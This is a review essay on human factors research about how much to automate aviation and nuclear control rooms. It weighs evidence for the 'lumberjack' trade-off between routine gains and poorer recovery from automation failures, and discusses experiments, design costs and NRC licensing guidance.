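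Researchers therefore lack a count of the failures that crews handled without harm. Such failures are hard to count because a crew may switch off a malfunctioning autopilot and fly on with little or no record of the event. Researchers would also need to compare similar aircraft, routes and weather, since differences in these could be mistaken for an effect of automation.

People who classify an accident already know how it ended, so they are more likely to judge a crew inattentive if it crashed than if it did the same things and landed. Researchers could test the tally by having several people classify the events independently, including some with good outcomes, and measuring how often they agree.

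Endsley also counts confusion and trouble with the controls as part of the lumberjack effect, which makes the accident record seem to support the effect more strongly. But these problems may owe more to a system's design than to how much it automates. In Endsley's count, 61 per cent of the events involved complex logic that behaved unexpectedly or inappropriately, and 38 per cent involved a wrong mode or an accidental disconnection. A simpler system with the same degree of automation might have avoided many of these problems.

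Only two events (8 per cent) involved false inputs to the automation, the kind of failure behind the 737 MAX crashes. This matters for the sceptics' argument about realistic failures, because experimenters who wanted to reproduce the most common problems on Gawron's list would start with working software whose logic the crew does not understand.

### Automating some tasks, or some flights

Later experiments have gone beyond varying how much of a single task is automated. Ruff and Calhoun describe a US Air Force study in which participants first assigned new photographic tasks to drones and then rerouted the drones to carry them out. The researchers set each job to either low or high automation. Participants completed both jobs faster when the automation levels matched than when they differed.

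The participants had found this study fairly easy, so the researchers ran another with more frequent and more difficult tasks. Matched settings again gave better performance on several tasks. With mixed settings, participants sometimes acted as if the automation were on a different setting. Ruff and Calhoun do not give the participants' professional background, so this is evidence about a realistic military task but not necessarily about trained drone operators.

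The finding does not fit well with a prediction based on degree of automation alone. Raising the automation of one job from low to high while the other stays low increases total automation and seems to make the work harder to follow. Raising the automation of the second job as well increases the total again but removes the mismatch, so an operator's understanding could get worse with the first step and better with the second. Such mismatches can arise in many places in a control room, where dozens of functions have different amounts of automation.

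In air traffic control, automation can also take charge of some aircraft while the controller handles the rest, rather than helping with one stage of the work on every aircraft. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, a Delft University of Technology dissertation by de Rooij (2025), concerns this way of dividing the work.

The usual definition of degree of automation is of little use when automation controls only some of the aircraft in a sector. In a sector with 20 aircraft, the same software might control five or 15, with the same authority over each. The stages and levels of automation are the same for every automated flight in both cases, but the controller's job is very different.

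A failure would be harder to handle in the second case even if the controller had stayed aware of the traffic, because the controller would suddenly have 15 extra aircraft to manage instead of five. Experimenters could test for lost awareness by handing back the same five aircraft in both cases and keeping the other ten under automatic control in the second. If controllers still took longer to understand those five when automation had been running more of the sector, the delay would be much better evidence of an out-of-the-loop problem.

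## Whether findings from students and simplified plants carry over to control rooms

The licensed crews at Halden differed in several ways from the students in most laboratory experiments. Any of these differences could explain why the crews showed no measurable loss.

Designers need to know why the crews coped. If crewmates caught what a lone operator would have missed, the result offers little reassurance about a reactor designed for one operator. If the crews coped because they could see that the software had stopped, the same crews might do badly with software that fails silently. The question is becoming more practical because small modular reactors and other new designs bring more automation, as Morrow and Hughes Green (2026) point out in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*.

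### Five differences that usually come together

Each difference between a laboratory and a control room could make the losses from automation smaller or larger:

| Difference | Why losses might be smaller in a control room | Why they might be larger |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Operators know the plant and train with equipment that fails | Years of reliable service build trust, and unused manual skills fade |
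| Crew work | A colleague may notice what one operator misses | Each operator may assume that another is watching |
| Realism of the task | Written procedures record how far the work has got | Long, quiet shifts and other duties draw attention away |
| Complexity of the plant | Other instruments offer a second chance to spot a fault | There are more places to look, and faults affect each other |
| How the failure happens | Alarms or a visible stop may announce it | Real failures can be silent, rare and unlike anything in training |

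*Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2021), the full account of Tao's procedure experiment, cites earlier research in which complacency affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not cure it. In the same research, automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, so working in a crew of three does not necessarily protect operators from it.

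An experiment that changes all five factors at once can't show which of them mattered. Some studies change only one or two, by testing students on a demanding process-control task, training participants for longer, or giving novices and operators the same nuclear work.

### A life-support system in the laboratory

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a microworld that has a lot in common with a control room. It simulates a space capsule's life-support system, which normally automatically keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits. Nine malfunctions can disrupt the oxygen or nitrogen supply, including a leaking valve, a faulty sensor and, as at Halden, a valve stuck open.

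When something breaks, a master alarm comes on. The participant has to work out the cause and order the right repair, which takes 60 seconds, while controlling the affected supply by hand. Tank levels, flow readings and history graphs appear only when the participant clicks on them, for ten seconds at a time, so the computer's log shows what each person checked. Participants also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

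The participants were 56 engineering students new to the task. They trained in a session of four and a half hours, passed a test on the faults, and returned on a second day. The researchers then assigned 14 to each of four conditions:

- no aid
- an aid that diagnosed the fault
- an aid that also listed the actions to take
- an aid that also carried out those actions once the participant had confirmed them

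The experiment had five blocks of 40 minutes, with six ordinary faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in the first block. The three aided groups had their aids in blocks two to four and worked without them in the fifth. At the end of the fourth block, the aid made its only mistake, a wrong diagnosis of an extra, seventh fault.

When the aids were right, the groups using them diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, while the group without an aid diagnosed about 91 per cent correctly. Participants with the most automated aid ordered the correct repair after 20.9 seconds on average, compared with about 28 seconds in the other two aided groups. They also kept the oxygen level in range for longer and reported the largest drop in workload.

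The losses afterwards were much narrower than one might expect from the lumberjack model. Once the aids were gone, no group had become worse at diagnosing faults, and participants were faster at it than in the first block. The only sign of harm was in controlling the oxygen supply by hand. The two groups that had kept doing this themselves improved considerably between the first block and the last, while the group whose aid had done it for them got slightly worse. The difference was significant, F(1,38) = 4.46, p < .05, but only in a test that pooled the two less automated groups, and Manzey and colleagues call the evidence weak.

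That weak result looks stronger in a meta-analysis of ranks. If two aids tie and the third does worse, Kendall's tau is −.816. One of the two scores behind the meta-analysts' figure of −.90 for automation that crosses from analysis to action is also −.816, and it probably came from this experiment.

The wrong diagnosis did more damage, but the damage depended on whether participants had an aid, not on how automated it was. Six of the 14 participants with the diagnosis aid followed the wrong diagnosis, as did seven with the second aid and five with the most automated one. Only one of the 14 without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault.

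Eleven of the 18 who followed the wrong advice had looked at every reading they needed to catch the mistake. They spent no longer on each reading than usual, whereas those who caught the mistake slowed down. The researchers suspect that the eleven looked at the readings without taking them in. A nuclear plant could easily require operators to check the software's work, but if the researchers are right, that rule would not be enough on its own.

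Having seen an aid fail may help more. In earlier experiments with a similar task, between 21 and 75 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and those who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to check too little. Licensed operators have seen many pumps and valves fail in training, but they may never have seen new procedure software fail. Their expertise may therefore protect them more against plant faults than against software errors.

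Another group, Lorenz and colleagues, had obtained a different result in 2002 with essentially the same task. They compared an aid that only recommended actions with one that acted by itself unless the user vetoed it. People recovered better from a complete failure of the aid when they had been using the more automated version. They had also spent longer checking its diagnoses, but the veto gave them a fixed interval for checking and practice effects were strong, so the cause is unclear. Manzey and colleagues describe this result as contrary evidence in their introduction, yet later cite the study as agreeing with their own. Even within one microworld, then, a detail such as the time allowed for a veto may reverse the effect of more automation.

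### The life-support task beside the valve test

The life-support task and the valve test at Halden differ in more than who took part:

| Feature | Life-support task | Valve test |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56 students working alone | 24 licensed operators in crews of three |
| Plant | Five subsystems on one screen | A whole boiling-water reactor |
| Versions each person used | One | All four |
| Time with the automation before taking over | Two hours | About half an hour in each run |
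| First sign of trouble | A master alarm | The software stops, or a final check shows an open valve |
| Work to take over | Diagnose faults and steady the supply by hand | Find the stuck valve and close a block valve |
| Automation after the failure | None in the last block | Still available for later procedures |
| Other work | Recording a reading and clicking an icon | Watching the plant, then a disturbance and a reactor trip |

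The work that people had to take over may explain much of the difference in results. Steadying an oxygen supply improves with practice, and the students with the most automated aid missed two hours of that practice. At Halden, closing the block valve took a single command. The difficult part was working out which valve had failed, and the students' diagnosis did not suffer in the life-support task. Someone who considered the student results one skill at a time might have predicted little or no loss in the valve test, without assuming anything about expertise.

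Time spent with the automation is another possible explanation, since the Halden crews had only a quarter as long as the students to lose touch with the work in each run. Neither experiment provides much evidence about faults that people have to discover unprompted.

### Training the participants for longer

Two experiments at Idaho National Laboratory used a mock chemical plant with some features of a small modular reactor. Participants heated water, mixed it with a fictitious chemical and supplied two customers, while keeping seven levels, temperatures and concentrations within range. *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) compared four versions, in which participants worked by hand, approved actions that the software suggested, chose which parts of the process to hand over ("adaptable" automation), or watched the software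 run everything.

The first experiment tested 101 psychology students for about an hour each. Awareness did not differ between the versions, but many participants lost control of the process and never regained it. The researchers suspected that people this inexperienced could not achieve acceptable awareness with any version. The sceptics worry that testing novices exaggerates the effect of automation, but it could also hide an effect in this way.

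For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 16 laboratory employees, four of whom had worked as process operators. Participants had to run the plant by hand for ten minutes without a safety shutdown before they could go on. They spent about ten hours on the study, used all four versions, and typically faced 32 pump faults. The table gives the average time that at least one quantity was out of range in the minute after each event:

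| Version | After a routine change in demand | After a pump fault | Shutdowns per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 8.0 seconds | 5.8 seconds | 0.06 |
| Approve suggestions | 6.7 seconds | 7.0 seconds | 0.06 |
| Adaptable | 2.2 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 0.11 |
| Automatic | 1.0 seconds | 16.7 seconds | 0.13 |

With each increase in automation, routine performance was better and performance during failures was worse, as the lumberjack model predicts. The trade-off remained after ten hours of experience. However, Le Blanc and colleagues report only averages for these comparisons, without significance tests, and the design probably exaggerates the contrast.

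A fault could begin only when all seven quantities were in range. With full automation they nearly always were, but people working by hand often had something out of range, so their faults began when the plant was steadier than usual for them. In the minute before a routine change, the manual group averaged 5.9 seconds out of range, slightly more than in the minute after a pump fault. The failing pump probably did add some time out of range. Participants with full automation also had to switch the pump to manual before they could adjust it, but that took only a couple of clicks and can't account for a gap of eleven seconds.

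The least successful participant accounted for a large share of the shutdowns. That person had 23, and the averages imply a total of about 46 if all 16 participants faced 32 faults.

The pump fault, like the stuck valve at Halden, was a plant fault that participants faced whichever version they were using. But some of the Idaho pumps slowed down without any explicit indication, while the Halden software stopped. This contrast fits the idea that how a failure appears matters more than whether it starts in the plant or in the software. It is only suggestive, because the two experiments also differed in participants, crew size and plant.

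The results give less support to the model's explanation for the loss. The simulation paused three times in each run so that participants could answer questions about the plant. On questions about recent events, they averaged 5.81 points out of 6 when working by hand and 5.73 with full automation. On questions about the current state, they did slightly worse by hand, perhaps because more was going wrong and the question was harder. People took nearly three times as long to bring the plant back into range after a fault, yet their awareness scores hardly differed. The questions may have been too easy to reveal a difference, since nearly everyone scored close to the maximum.

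Practice with faults reduced the time out of range after a fault from 15.1 seconds on the first day of testing to 8.1 on the fourth, averaged over all four versions. Control-room crews have far more practice than this, so their losses may be smaller in absolute terms. We can't tell from the daily averages whether practice narrows the gap between manual and automatic control. Le Blanc and colleagues proposed repeating the work with real operators in a full-scale control-room simulator.

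### Students following nuclear procedures

Tao's experiment used a more realistic plant, but its participants were also inexperienced. Twenty students in nuclear engineering and related subjects dealt with a ruptured steam generator tube, each working alone at four screens modelled on a control room. They had three hours of training and at least three practice runs. Every student used paper procedures, images of the same pages on a screen, and software that displayed the readings and controls needed for each step but left the actions to the student.

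The experimenters froze each run once and asked the students about the plant. The share of correct answers fell by about 5 percentage points from paper to images, which was not significant, and by another 11 points from images to software, which was significant (p = .002). The images and the software were both on screen, so the change from paper to screens cannot explain the 11-point drop. Qing and colleagues think the students came to rely on the screen with the procedure and neglected the other three screens.

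With the software, students noticed less of what was happening and were worse at predicting what would happen next, but their understanding of what the readings meant did not differ significantly (p = .62). This may help reconcile Tao's result with the higher awareness scores at Halden, because the Halden questionnaire depended more on understanding than on having noticed a particular value. Software that leads people through the relevant readings could improve their understanding but make them notice less, in experts and students alike.

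Tao's workload result is weaker than the overall score suggests, because only physical demand differed significantly when the researchers analysed the six components separately. The software saved students some searching and switching between pages, but there is little evidence that it reduced their mental effort. The experiment found better routine performance and lower awareness, but it did not test whether students would recover more slowly from a software failure, because the researchers never made the software fail.

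In *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure*, Schreck and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of more powerful procedure software, again with students working alone. Under management by consent, the software acted when the participant told it to. Under management by exception, it carried on by itself unless the participant was needed. The scenario came from a real emergency procedure. Depending on the measure, 30 to 44 students provided usable data.

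Students using the more automated version responded to a secondary task in 10.1 seconds instead of 12.5. But they also felt more time pressure, 28 points against 19 on a 100-point scale, and their overall workload did not fall. In ratings made during the run, workload rose for checking readings and carrying out responses but not for watching for changes. The article reports an F of 1.23 for this difference between tasks, which is probably a misprint, since the reported effect size of .18 corresponds to an F of about 7.9.

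The lumberjack model predicts that workload falls as automation increases. The Halden crews did not report this drop, and the students did not show it either, so the crews' expertise is not needed to explain the Halden result. Software that sets its own pace may leave both experts and novices hurrying to keep up.

Schreck and colleagues also compared their participants with students from an earlier experiment who had worked in crews of three without automation. Those working alone with automation reported a lower overall workload, 22 against 31. By far the largest gap was in the effort of listening to speech, which averaged 10 for the lone students and 70 for the crews, but people who work alone have hardly anyone to listen to. Anyone comparing a student who has an automated aid with a crew that has none could easily mistake the effect of removing the colleagues for an effect of the software.

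Watkins, Grasso and colleagues report two experiments for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*. The first compared the same two kinds of software. They too found that more automation sometimes increased workload and time pressure, while responses became faster in only some tasks. Trust in the software did not differ significantly between the versions. The first experiment closely resembles Schreck's in its tasks and measures, so the two publications may share data and should not count as independent confirmation.

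### Novices and former operators on the same tasks

The Commission began this research programme because much of its guidance rested on studies from aviation, defence and other fields. It wanted evidence from nuclear tasks, but licensed operators are hard to recruit. The programme therefore adopted the "equal but different" principle of simplifying a task until it is about as demanding for a novice as the full task is for an expert.

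The first three large experiments tested novices. The fourth, described in Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2023), *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 2*, used formerly licensed operators to check whether the earlier findings held. The operators worked on both a full-scale simulator with traditional analogue controls and a digital simulator that covered part of the work.

Real crews can take many routes through an emergency, which makes their results hard to compare. The researchers therefore had a former operator on their team play the senior operator and direct the work. Watkins and colleagues explain that this made participants' experiences as similar as possible to those in the novice experiments. It also gave participants less say in what the crew did next, and taking over from failed automation depends heavily on such decisions.

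Students' and operators' results agreed in important respects on the measures the programme was designed to study. The NRC says the fourth experiment further validated the findings from novices. In a later reanalysis, the NRC reports that students and operators both rated their workload lower than physiological measures suggested, and that both needed repeated attempts to carry out some actions. A control that experienced operators also struggle to use is probably a poor one, so students can help find such problems.

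This agreement does not show that students and operators respond alike when automation fails, because the comparison covered workload and the execution of set tasks, not recovery after different degrees of automation. Two groups can find the same button awkward and still differ greatly in how quickly they realise that a valve is open. Students are also less proficient than operators after extensive training, even on nuclear tasks in a simplified simulator.

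Research at Idaho National Laboratory has varied the simulator as well as the people. Park, Boring and colleagues (2022) compare professional and student operators on the Rancor Microworld, and *Human performance analysis depending on operator expertise* extends the comparison to simulators of different complexity. In this research, 20 students and 20 licensed operators from a Korean plant used the microworld, and the same numbers of each used a more complex simulator.

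Crossing the two factors in this way can separate the effect of expertise from that of plant complexity. If students do worse than operators only on the complex simulator, for example, the effect of expertise will not show up in a simple microworld. However, the researchers designed the work to collect data on human error, not to compare degrees of automation. Adding low- and high-automation conditions, with a failure in each, would directly test whether the trade-off depends on expertise or plant complexity.

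### What a microworld can and cannot stand in for

In their classic 1993 defence of microworlds, Berndt Brehmer and Dietrich Dörner argued that ordinary laboratory tasks are often too simple to reveal how people deal with complexity, while real workplaces are too complex for researchers to tell what caused what. Like a real plant, a microworld changes over time and hides some of its workings, but the experimenter decides what happens and when. In the life-support task, for example, researchers could tell from the log of mouse clicks that people had checked the right readings and still missed the mistake. That would be very hard to establish by watching a crew talk and move among dozens of displays.

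Experimental control does not guarantee that the causes that matter in a microworld also matter in a plant. A student may recover slowly because two hours of automation gave them too little practice at a skill they had just learned, but an operator with ten years of experience is unlikely to have that problem. In their response to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning prefer to build knowledge from prototypes and experiments in complex settings rather than rely on "models of questionable predictive value". Findings from realistic experiments may not carry over to every plant either. The Halden valve test used one procedure system and one kind of fault, so someone designing different software for another reactor still has to decide how much of its result applies.

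Simulators also vary too much to be simply divided into realistic and unrealistic. Blackett's *Evaluation of a Basic Principle SMR Simulator* describes a teaching simulator of three small reactors that the International Atomic Energy Agency had provided to the Halden project. The researchers wanted to know what else they could learn with it. After a small trial with two former control-room operators, working one at a time, they marked each feature of the set-up green if it was usable as it stood or with minor changes, yellow if it needed moderate changes, and red if it needed a redesign. The same simulator could therefore be adequate for studying how people watch several reactors but not how they diagnose a fault.

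Jing Xing and Niav Hughes Green of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took a firmer position in their 2024 commentary on Skraaning and Jamieson's article. They shared the concern that simple multitasking experiments in the laboratory generally do not predict how people perform with automation in complex process control. Their view carries some weight because they are specialists at a regulator, and it supports the sceptics' warning against applying laboratory averages directly to a control room.

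Not every experiment with students should be dismissed. Hughes Green has helped to run several for the Commission, and these keep recognisable nuclear tasks and procedures, unlike generic multitasking experiments. The evidence from process control suggests that whether a finding carries over depends on the particular skill and failure involved. The Idaho results give designers reason to worry about a plant fault that develops quietly while the automation runs everything, even with trained people watching. The life-support results suggest that designers should worry less about whether operators can diagnose a fault once an alarm has sounded, and more about any delicate manual control that the software has taken over.

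## Whether designers should rely on the prediction

Designers have to choose how much to automate long before researchers agree on what happens when the automation fails. In the 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, David Kaber and the commentators argued over whether levels and degrees of automation help with that choice. Most found this framework incomplete, but they disagreed over whether to refine it, combine it with other methods or abandon it.

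### Refining the framework or dropping it

Kaber proposes that each level of automation come with an account of people's performance, workload and situation awareness, both in normal conditions and when something goes wrong, because a scheme that only lists who does what leaves designers guessing about the consequences. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) gives the example of the levels of driving automation set out by SAE, an engineering society. As EE World describes the proposal, drivers at the third level, conditional automation, would do more than SAE's definition implies, particularly in navigating, monitoring the surroundings and stepping in.

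Wickens argues that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model can answer some of Kaber's concerns about design. One simple version, from Wickens's slides *The lumberjack analogy of automation dependence*, equates a low degree of automation with support for situation awareness and a high degree with aggressive support for decisions and actions. A designer can use that distinction without ranking every device in a plant. According to Kaber, the more elaborate versions have to account for sudden changes in how people respond from one level of automation to the next. The proposed boundary between analysing information and choosing an action would mark one such change.

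Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail would help, because a finer model needs more data. They cite a 1985 warning about methods for dividing work between people and machines, which relied on large amounts of data about human performance: "Such data do not now exist, and they probably never will." The number of possible combinations supports their doubt. Four stages with three possible levels each give 3⁴ = 81 combinations, even before varying the task or the type of failure. The main Halden experiment compared four conditions. A good model would spare researchers from testing all 81 combinations, but they would first need evidence that it predicts the untested ones.

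Kaber gave two reasons for keeping the framework: it is handy, and researchers have nothing better to offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning question how handy a model can be if it predicts poorly, and they think the second reason discourages researchers from looking for alternatives. They suspect that the concepts are still wrong after 65 years of refinement. In the slides for their talk that year, they warn that such models could mislead designers into building unsafe systems, and that ineffective advice could discredit human factors guidance in general.

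Thomas Sheridan, who helped to invent the levels of automation, also doubted that dividing work between people and machines could become a science. EE World quotes him as expecting the design of large systems to remain mostly "a matter of experience, art, and iterative trial and error". According to Kaber, Missy Cummings thought the levels were useful for classifying systems but not for designing them. *Automation and the Human Factors Race to Catch Up* (2018) sides with Kaber but calls for richer models, more complex experiments and field studies.

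Kaber later sorted the proposals by the design phase they suit. Kaber recommends the degree-of-automation approach in the concept phase, to make a first division of the work that takes failures into account, and again in detailed design, to look for divisions that would help people cope with a failure. For testing prototypes, Kaber recommends other methods, several of which involve watching people work with the system. This gives the lumberjack model a modest role in design, where it helps designers raise early questions that they can answer through later tests.

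### Airlines and drilling engineers

Kaber cited SAE's adoption of levels of driving automation as a sign that practitioners find such levels useful. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that two industries had tried levels and been disappointed.

The first example comes from a 2013 report on flight-deck automation for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Several airlines at first defined levels of automation as a strict hierarchy in their policies. After using these policies in training and in flight, they concluded that no such hierarchy existed. A pilot can separately switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight director, which displays guidance for the pilot to follow. If one pilot steers by hand with the automatic throttle on and another does the reverse, neither cockpit is clearly more automated. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose the combination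 that suited the situation.

The second is from oil drilling. At a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop in September 2014, Clinton Chapman, a chief software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, said a technical group had spent five or six meetings going through two well-known sets of levels. Chapman asked whether anyone present found the concept useful, and nobody said yes. Jamieson asked from the audience whether the group really found it useless. Chapman answered that it was an abstraction and not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

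The levels are supposed to help these people, so their rejection matters. But the drilling story is an anecdote from one workshop, told by a critic of the framework, and the airlines rejected the levels as rules for operating an aircraft. Neither group measured how well people coped when automation failed. An airline could find the levels useless and still see its pilots struggle more after long stretches on autopilot.

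The examples show that a designer often can't tell which of two real systems the model predicts will make failures harder to handle. Control rooms have the same problem, as the attempt to classify Halden's scenarios by degree of automation suggested. When Jamieson and Skraaning worked on highly automated nuclear plants, they also found no useful guidance in the research on levels of automation on two questions. One was whether operators should deal with many separate automatic devices or with one system that represents them all. The other was whether one crew member should handle the automation or the whole crew should share the job.

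### Choosing procedure software

Some choices are simple enough for the model to apply. Suppose a plant can buy either of two versions of its valve-test software. One displays each step with the relevant readings, and the operators send the commands. The other sends the commands itself while the operators watch. The second version clearly has the higher degree of automation.

A designer who trusts the lumberjack model would choose the display version, or look for a compromise in which the software prepares each command and waits for approval. The Idaho chemical-plant experiment tentatively supports this compromise, since participants who approved the software's suggestions handled pump faults almost as well as those working by hand.

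A sceptic would not reject the executing version because of its degree of automation, and could point to the Halden crews, who showed no measurable loss with similar software. But Jamieson and Skraaning's position doesn't by itself justify automating. If the model can't predict the effect, the plant has to measure it by testing prototypes of both versions with licensed crews. It would also have to decide things that the degree of automation doesn't determine, such as what the screen shows when the software stops and which operator watches it.

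The two sides would also choose different failures for the tests. Wickens and colleagues would want the software itself to fail, and would measure routine performance as well. The sceptics would want failures taken from operating experience, occurring in the middle of other problems. A scenario in which a faulty sensor indicates that a stuck valve has shut could satisfy both sides. The display version would show the crew the false reading, and the executing version would act on it.

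### What a wrong choice would cost

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the crews run procedures like this 100 times a year, and the executing version saves €100 of work each time, or €10,000 a year. A fault interrupts one run in 200, or one every two years. If the crew handles it badly, the plant shuts down at a cost of €1 million.

If the executing version raises the chance of a shutdown after a fault by *d*, the expected extra cost per year is:

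0.5 × *d* × €1,000,000 = €500,000 × *d*

This equals the €10,000 saving when *d* is 0.02. The executing version is therefore worth buying only if it raises the chance of a shutdown by less than two percentage points. The lumberjack model predicts that *d* is above zero, but not whether *d* is above 0.02.

Testing can't easily answer that either. If 5 per cent of faults led to a shutdown with the display version and 7 per cent with the other, researchers would need about 2,200 independent runs with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Simulator tests can reveal a confusing screen or a very large drop in performance, but not a difference this small.

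Kaber's second reason for keeping the framework is at its most persuasive here. When failures are too rare to measure and very costly, even a rough warning may be better than none. Suppose the designer thinks the model may be right, in which case *d* is 0.05 and the executing version costs an extra €25,000 a year. If the model is wrong, *d* is zero. The display version is the better choice if the probability that the model is right is above:

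10,000 / 25,000 = 40 per cent

If a badly handled fault cost €100 million instead of €1 million, the threshold would drop to 0.4 per cent, so a designer who thought the model had even a small chance of being right would rely on its prediction.

This argument assumes, however, that only the executing version can cause a rare and costly failure. An operator working through the steps by hand might send a wrong command that the software would not. Suppose this leads to the same loss once in 10,000 runs. At €100 million per loss, the display version then costs an extra €1 million a year, and the threshold becomes:

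(10,000 + 1,000,000) / 2,500,000 = 40 per cent

High stakes alone are no longer a reason to choose the display version, because they make both kinds of error more serious. A warning about failures helps a designer only if it comes with an estimate of the errors that automation prevents. The model predicts better routine performance, but designers can't tell from an average gain in speed or accuracy how often the software prevents a serious mistake.

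The plant could make a wrong choice easier to reverse by installing the executing version with the automatic commands switched off, then enabling them for one procedure at a time after testing. It would still pay for software it might never fully use, and crews might confuse procedures that run themselves with those that don't, as happened with the mixed settings in the Air Force drone experiments.

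### What US regulators ask for

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not set a general degree of automation for control rooms. Its staff review how an applicant divided the work between people and machines, a step called function allocation. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who work for the Commission, explain in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* that the current guidance, NUREG-0711, dates from 2012 and its main technical basis for this step from 1983. They doubt that such old methods still suit modern digital control rooms.

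They start by asking whether safety or another need makes complete automation mandatory, and whether it is achievable. Very few tasks meet both conditions. The valve test meets neither, since crews can do it by hand and the software can't deal with a stuck valve. The crew and the software therefore have to share the work, but the two questions don't determine which parts each should do.

Dickerson and colleagues searched for better methods published since 1983 and found that many are qualitative and descriptive. This is close to the prediction in the sceptics' 1985 source. They also looked at guidance on adaptive automation, which changes how much it does as conditions change. They report that existing guidance covers some aspects, such as monitoring the automation and detecting its failures, but does not adequately cover what should trigger a change or how the operators' roles shift when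 one happens.

Newer rules leave the choice with the applicant. Morrow and Hughes Green report that in 2026 the Commission finalised Part 53, a set of licensing rules for advanced reactors. The rules require designs to reflect "state-of-the-art human factors principles" wherever people are expected to perform or support safety or emergency functions. How much human factors work the applicant has to do depends on whether the plant can bring an accident under control by itself or needs its operators to act. Under companion guidance, the Commission's staff can look more closely at designs that are new, highly automated or especially dependent on people for safety.

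The defenders' description of the danger has influenced the regulator's thinking. Morrow and Hughes Green warn that awareness can decline when people rarely intervene, that quiet periods can end in a sudden surge of work, and that operators can lose skills they seldom use. They want applicants to show how people and automation will work together, and to make the automation's behaviour clear on the displays, but they don't make it a rule that less automation is safer.

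The final check, integrated system validation, is closer to what the sceptics recommend. Operators work through a wide range of realistic normal and abnormal scenarios, and the applicant must show that their workload and performance stay within acceptable limits. This could show that crews cope acceptably with the executing version of the procedure software, but not whether they would have coped better with the display version, unless the plant tested both.
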